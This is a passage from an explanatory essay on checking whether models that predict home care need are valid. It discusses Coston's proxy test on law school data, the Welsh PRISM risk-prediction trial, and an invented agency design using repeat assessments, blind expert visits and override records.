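Coston tried the test on American law school data. A simple model used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether students' first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students and the best predicted for 2.4%. The result for race, recorded as White or not, was inconclusive. Race was the best predicted outcome for 91% of students. The result for a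 second model, trained to hide race, was also inconclusive.

The 91% is weaker evidence than it seems, because 93% of the people in the data were White. Suppose a model's output contained no information. Calibration would give everyone a 93% chance of being White and a 50% chance of above-median grades. The ranking used log loss, which would average 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so the model would fail. Race would also seem better predicted than grades for every White student, or 93% of the total. Calibration doesn't remove this effect of the difference in frequency, though Coston intends it to remove such effects.

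Race is still a concern because its AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.63 to 0.76 for the permissible proxies, and AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. To make average losses comparable, a care agency could choose proxies that are about equally common, or divide each average loss by the loss from giving everyone the average probability.

Even without this problem, an inconclusive result does not prove that a model is good or bad. The test limits how often bad models pass, but not how often good models fail to pass. Suppose an agency tests 100 models, 10 of which are bad, meaning that they predict region at least as well as need. At the usual 5% level, nine or ten of the bad models will get an inconclusive result. If the samples are so small that only half of the 90 good models pass, 45 good models will also get an inconclusive result. Fewer than one in five inconclusive results would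 then come from a bad model.

Passing is also limited evidence of validity. If an agency uses past hours of care as its permissible proxy, a model that predicts past hours well will pass, whether or not those hours matched what people needed. When the result is inconclusive, Coston advises collecting more data first. If that doesn't help, the analyst should reconsider the target rather than keep adjusting the model until it passes.

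### Groups, levels and people outside the records

Predictions can agree well with an independent measure on average but poorly for one group or at one end of the scale. The agency should therefore compare predictions with that measure within each group and each band of predicted need, especially near the cut-off. Tests for differential item functioning can help identify suspect items, but they don't replace this comparison, because they rely on other items from the same assessment.

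The people in the test data may also differ from those the model will be used on. Coston and colleagues cite a study of lending in which differences in accuracy between groups looked smaller among applicants who had received loans than among all applicants. Home care agencies have a similar problem because they hold scores only for people who asked for an assessment and got one. An agency testing a model meant for people nobody has visited has to assess some of them, perhaps a random sample from local doctors' lists.

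### What happens once people use the model

A valid prediction doesn't guarantee a useful decision. *The Standards* gives the example of a school district that tests children's readiness for kindergarten and turns away those with low scores. The scores may be very accurate at predicting who will do well in kindergarten, but the children with low scores may be the ones who would gain most from going.

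*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of PRISM, a model that predicts a patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. The trial included 32 Welsh general practices with 230,099 patients. The practices started using PRISM in random order, so the researchers could compare periods with and without it. The practices were supposed to find high-risk patients and help them stay out of hospital, but emergency admissions rose by 1%, attendances at emergency departments by 3%, time in hospital by 3% and costs by £76 per patient.

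This doesn't show that the predictions were wrong, because the trial didn't prescribe what practices should do with them, and staff logged in only about eight times per practice. It's also unclear from patients' survey answers whether anyone benefited. Physical health scores improved a little, but in both periods the patients at highest risk of admission had better scores than those at lowest risk. A sound measure should show the reverse, so the scoring may have gone wrong.

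*Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* describes risk prediction tools as generally more accurate and consistent than clinical opinion. It also cites a review of 36 studies in which case management for vulnerable patients made no significant difference to deaths, total costs or use of services.

### A design for a home care model

An invented example can show how the checks fit together. An agency has 20,000 clients, who receive an average of 4 hours of help a week, and wants to use a model's predictions to help decide who gets high support. As in the running example, scores have a reliability of 0.8 and the cut-off is 60.

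| Part | People | Staff hours | View it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two assessments | 400 | 1,200 | Standard scores make good targets |
| Blind expert visit | 500, of whom 100 get two visits | 3,600 | The choice of target matters most; analysts should model the measurement |
| Follow-up of unmet need | 1,000 | 500 | The choice of target matters most; a prediction should not decide |
| Recorded overrides | All clients | 1,000 | A prediction should not decide |

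The agency draws 400 clients at random, and a second assessor visits each of them without seeing the first score. The second visit is on a different day because the paired assessors in Australian care homes saw residents on the same day and so shared some errors. 400 pairs are enough to estimate a correlation of 0.80 to within about 0.04. A correlation closer to 0.5 would remove much of the case for using standard scores as targets, at least in this agency. A high correlation would be evidence that the scores are consistent, but both assessors could still be making the same mistakes.

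**Blind expert visit.** An experienced nurse or occupational therapist from outside the agency visits each of 500 randomly chosen clients at home for about four hours. The expert judges how much help the person needs without seeing the score, the model's prediction or the current care plan. A second expert separately visits 100 of these clients to measure how closely experts agree.

The agency then trains three models, one on scores, one on past hours of care and one on an estimate of need from a measurement model. None of them may use the experts' judgements. If the first model matches the experts much better than the second, the choice of target matters as much as critics think. If the third does better still, especially for groups whose scores are too low, modelling the measurement is worth the extra work.

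The sample must include enough people from each group. Suppose the experts' judgements, on the same scale as the scores, have a random error with a standard deviation of 6. The difference between a score and a judgement has a standard deviation of √(5² + 6²) ≈ 7.8. If 100 of the 500 clients belong to a minority group, the agency can estimate the group's bias to within 1.7 points, which is enough to detect scores that are 4 points too low. With only 20 people from the group, the margin is 3.5 points and the agency could easily miss the problem. In that case, it should invite more people from the group.

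**Follow-up of unmet need.** Three months after the decision, an interviewer from outside the agency asks 1,000 people, including people who were refused help, whether they went without help with washing, meals or using the toilet in the past week. Among people who get the same hours of help from the agency and from relatives, those with higher predicted need should report more unmet need. If they don't, the model is missing something that matters to them. Comparing people who get different hours would be misleading, because someone with great needs and enough help has no unmet need to report. If offices start using the model in random order, as the Welsh practices did, the same interviews will also show whether using it leaves fewer people without help.

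Before seeing the model's result, each assessor records whether a client should get high support. The assessor then makes a final decision after seeing the result and gives a reason for any change. For the 500 clients in the expert sample, the agency can compare both decisions with the expert's. This shows how often the algorithm is wrong, which the Ombudsman did not measure in the argument over Australia's assessment tool.

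Even 500 cases are barely enough. Suppose the experts judge the model to be wrong for 20% of people and, as in the earlier example, assessors correct 60% of the wrong results and spoil 10% of the right ones. Overrides then fix 60 of the 500 results and spoil 40, a net gain of 4 percentage points with a margin of error of 3.9. With 300 cases, the margin would be 5 points and the agency couldn't tell whether overrides helped.

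### The cost, and whether experts know what need is

The whole design takes about 6,300 staff hours, or nearly four full-time staff for a year. The agency provides over 4 million hours of help in that time, so the check takes about 0.15% as much staff time as the care. An agency with 500 clients would have to give every client the expert visit. Small agencies could share a study, although one agency's habits might not show in the pooled results. The visits are also a burden on frail people, and those who refuse them may differ from those who agree.

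A more fundamental objection is that an expert's judgement isn't need either. It is what Bradshaw calls normative need, like the points on the Barthel index. Experts may also disagree. Home care nurses in the Netherlands have assessed clients' needs since 2015, and Brabers, de Groot and Groenewegen (2019), in *Practice variation among home care nurses*, note that the nurses have no guidelines for this. Researchers know little about how much the nurses' assessments vary. *Practice variation in home care nursing* looked for studies in which nurses assessed people with similar needs differently, but found so few that it widened the search to other kinds of care.

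There is some evidence that assessments can be fairly uniform. *Practice variation in the Dutch long-term care* compared how often people in different regions were granted institutional care. After adjustment for differences between the people, the regions differed by only about 3 percentage points around an average of 29%. But a comparison of regions can miss differences between assessors, because a strict assessor and a generous one in the same region could cancel each other out. The design therefore sends two experts to some clients.

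Experts can make mistakes and still provide a useful check, as long as their mistakes have different causes from the errors in the scores. This is more likely when an expert makes a long visit and hasn't seen the file. Experts who trained in the same profession as the agency's assessors may still share the assessors' blind spots. For instance, both may think a weekly shower is enough for a woman who has washed every day of her life.

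The agency can partly guard against this by asking each client, before the expert gives an opinion, how much help they want and with what. It should report the client's answer and the expert's separately. If the model's predictions closely match the experts' answers but not the clients', the model predicts normative need rather than felt need, and the agency should describe it that way to the people whose care depends on it.
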